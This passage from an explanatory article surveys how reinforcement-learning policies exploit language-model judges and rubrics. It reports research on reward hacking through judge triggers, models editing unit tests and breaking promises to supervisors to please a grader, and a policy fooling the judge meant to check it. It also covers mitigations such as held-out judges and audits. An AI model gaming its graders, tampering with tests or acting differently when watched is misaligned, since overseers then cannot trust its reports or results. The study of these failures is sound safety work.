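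Whether a judge tends to pass wrong answers or fail correct ones therefore depends on what it checks, as well as on whether it is a script or a language model. One reward model in the survey, used as a judge, passed only 2 per cent of wrong answers but failed 39 per cent of correct ones.

### How training exploits a judge

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Their effect depends on

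$$J = 1 - P(\text{pass}\mid\text{violation}) - P(\text{fail}\mid\text{acceptable})$$

which is 0.85 for the judge in the 1,000-response example. In theory, learning slows in proportion to *J* and stops when *J* reaches zero. One seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent under correct rewards. Another model of similar size collapsed at 30 per cent, so this tolerance is not universal.

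Errors that a policy can trigger are much more dangerous. In an experiment on arithmetic, researchers rigged a checker to accept wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. When the feature was an opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

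Some real language-model judges also have triggers, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, that make them accept an answer with no content. With these triggers, the average false-pass rate was 80.6 per cent for Llama 3 70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". CGPO uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge factual accuracy. Its prompt and task are different, so the 80.6 per cent rate may not apply, but Meta could test the judge with the same triggers.

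Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured subtler exploitation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. A language-model judge marked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training, then marked the same answers.

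Before training, the judges' errors were:

| Judge | Subject | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts. Measured the same way, the judge in the 1,000-response example wrongly credits only 0.5 per cent, although it misses a tenth of the violations.

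Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The model trained against the weak medical judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained against the strong judge kept improving.

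This is good evidence that training can increase a judge's error rate, though each configuration had only one run. CGPO's gate would change the incentive, because a response wrongly credited with meeting one criterion would get no reward if it failed any other, but the entire reward if it passed the rest.

### When the judge checks the wrong thing

A judge can also apply a criterion correctly and still reward a bad response. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The rubrics gave about 90 per cent of their weight to what an answer should contain and very little to what it should avoid.

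CGPO's factuality judge has a similar gap. It is prompted to check whether the response contains the information in the stored answer, so a response could give the right answer, add several false claims and still pass. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also puts Paris in Asia will pass.

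Their remedy is to attack the rubric before training. One language model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that it is bad. Another model revises the rubric until the response fails, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The revision reduces false passes, and the review is meant to limit new false fails. The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for rubrics improved using ordinary responses instead of deliberate attacks, and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. In reinforcement learning, the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

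### Calibrating each criterion

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) use human experts to find ambiguous criteria. An expert writes a criterion, marks a sample response by hand, and checks that the language-model judge agrees. The expert then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This tests for both false passes and false fails. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed a response for the phrase "his heart". The expert fixed this false fail by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

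Mehta and colleagues also put the correct answer into factual criteria, so that the judge doesn't have to supply it, and split up criteria that are too broad to mark reliably. Splitting should help with the most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' data, where the judge marked a two-part requirement as met after finding only one part. But more criteria mean more chances of a false fail. Prompts in ComplexConstraints have a median of 19 criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 2 per cent of criteria independently, a gate that required all 19 would reject 32 per cent of perfect responses. Mehta and colleagues instead reward the share of criteria met, so one false fail lowers a perfect response's reward by about 5 per cent.

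Mehta and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The share of criteria the model met on new prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. It also improved on two outside benchmarks, by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points, so the gain probably didn't come only from exploiting one judge. But they report no error rate for the judge and no run with uncalibrated criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed. Calibration is a sensible precaution, but it tests the judge on responses that an expert thought of, and a policy may find others.

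### Learning to side with the grader

Training may also teach a model, more generally, to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to see in ordinary behaviour because, whenever the grader is right, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one whose goal is to do the task properly.

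The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore taught models different things about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

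They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted.

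Another of their tests is closer to pass-or-fail judging. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of these models opposite beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred, with users, OpenAI's leadership or the law favouring the other style. In gpt-oss-120b, the copies differed by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before Redwood's training. In Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

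The results imply that a high pass rate does not show why a model passes. A model that has learned to satisfy its safety judge may behave differently where it expects no judge, even if the judge made no mistakes in training. But Højmark and colleagues did not test CGPO or any other constrained method, or compare pass-or-fail judges with graded rewards, so their results give no reason to think that gating causes more reward-seeking than a weighted sum does. Their evidence about change over time comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

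### More judges and stricter verdicts

Asking several judges the same question can reduce errors, but the effect depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. If every judge has the error rates in the 1,000-response example and they err independently, the results are:

| A response passes if | Violations that pass | Acceptable responses that fail | Violations among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
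| One judge accepts it | 10% | 5% | 0.55% |
| Both of two judges accept it | 1% | 9.75% | 0.06% |
| Either of two judges accepts it | 19% | 0.25% | 0.99% |
| At least two of three judges accept it | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.15% |

A majority vote reduces both errors, while requiring all the judges to agree reduces false passes but increases false fails. But real judges make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine frontier models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. A policy that finds a trigger that fools all the judges can pass under any of these rules.

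Each judge in CGPO's mixture checks a different property, so the mixture is not a vote of this kind. An extra judge adds its own false fails without correcting another judge's verdict. It can still block an exploit that has a visible side effect. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to get false passes by overwhelming a language-model judge with complicated text. Adding a general check on style stopped this exploit.

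A developer can also require a margin, for example by passing a response only if the safety judge gives "safe" a probability of at least 90 per cent. This reduces false passes but increases false fails. Suppose the margin cut missed violations from 10 to 2 per cent and raised false fails from 5 to 20 per cent. Violations would fall from 0.55 to 0.13 per cent of passes, but training would lose many more good responses. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, its chance of getting at least one pass in eight attempts would fall from 55 to 49 per cent.

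Accepting more false fails to get fewer false passes may be worthwhile. In one coding experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, with *J* fixed at 0.3, mostly false fails led to a score of 16.0 and mostly false passes to 14.6, compared with 20.8 without errors. But a margin doesn't catch violations that the judge confidently accepts, and a policy is most likely to exploit those. A margin can also distort behaviour when two judges penalise opposite faults. A stricter safety judge would reject more of the careful answers to sensitive questions, and a stricter false-refusal judge would reject more of the partial ones, so a good answer between full help and refusal might fail both.

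### Held-out judges and human audits

A held-out judge scores the policy's responses but does not affect the reward. It therefore changes neither error during training, but it can reveal a rise in false passes early enough for the developer to stop. Xu and colleagues similarly measured safety with a separate classifier, though only to evaluate their models. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward was still rising near the end, long after the outside judges' scores had peaked.

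They also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to give the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

Held-out judges can have the same blind spots as the training judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check it. A reward-seeking model might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. And if a developer repeatedly uses a held-out judge to choose between models, the judge's errors begin to affect which model is chosen. Using a trusted judge for part of the training has a more direct effect, but in the experiment with rigged checkers, preventing collapse required a correct verdict every second step.

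Human audits can reduce either error, depending on which responses people read. Auditors who read only passing responses will find only false passes, and correcting the judge on those alone may make it too strict, so they need to read some failing responses as well. Audits should also include recent responses from the policy, because a judge's record on older ones can be misleading. In the 1,000-response example, an auditor would at first have to read about 540 passing responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation, but only 29 once training had raised the share of violations among passing responses to 10 per cent.

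*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines how to predict which known flaws in a judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which retraining a judge on known triggers cut the average number of false passes per run from 655 to 42. The retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false passes, but a new search still found triggers that worked between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

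In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) combined several of these precautions. They trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The plans grew much longer in early experiments, partly because longer plans meet more criteria and language-model judges favour length, so the researchers set a strict length limit. They had other frontier models mark the results, and machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70 per cent of research goals. They also approved 84 per cent of the criteria, and even a perfect judge would have had little reason to enforce the rest.
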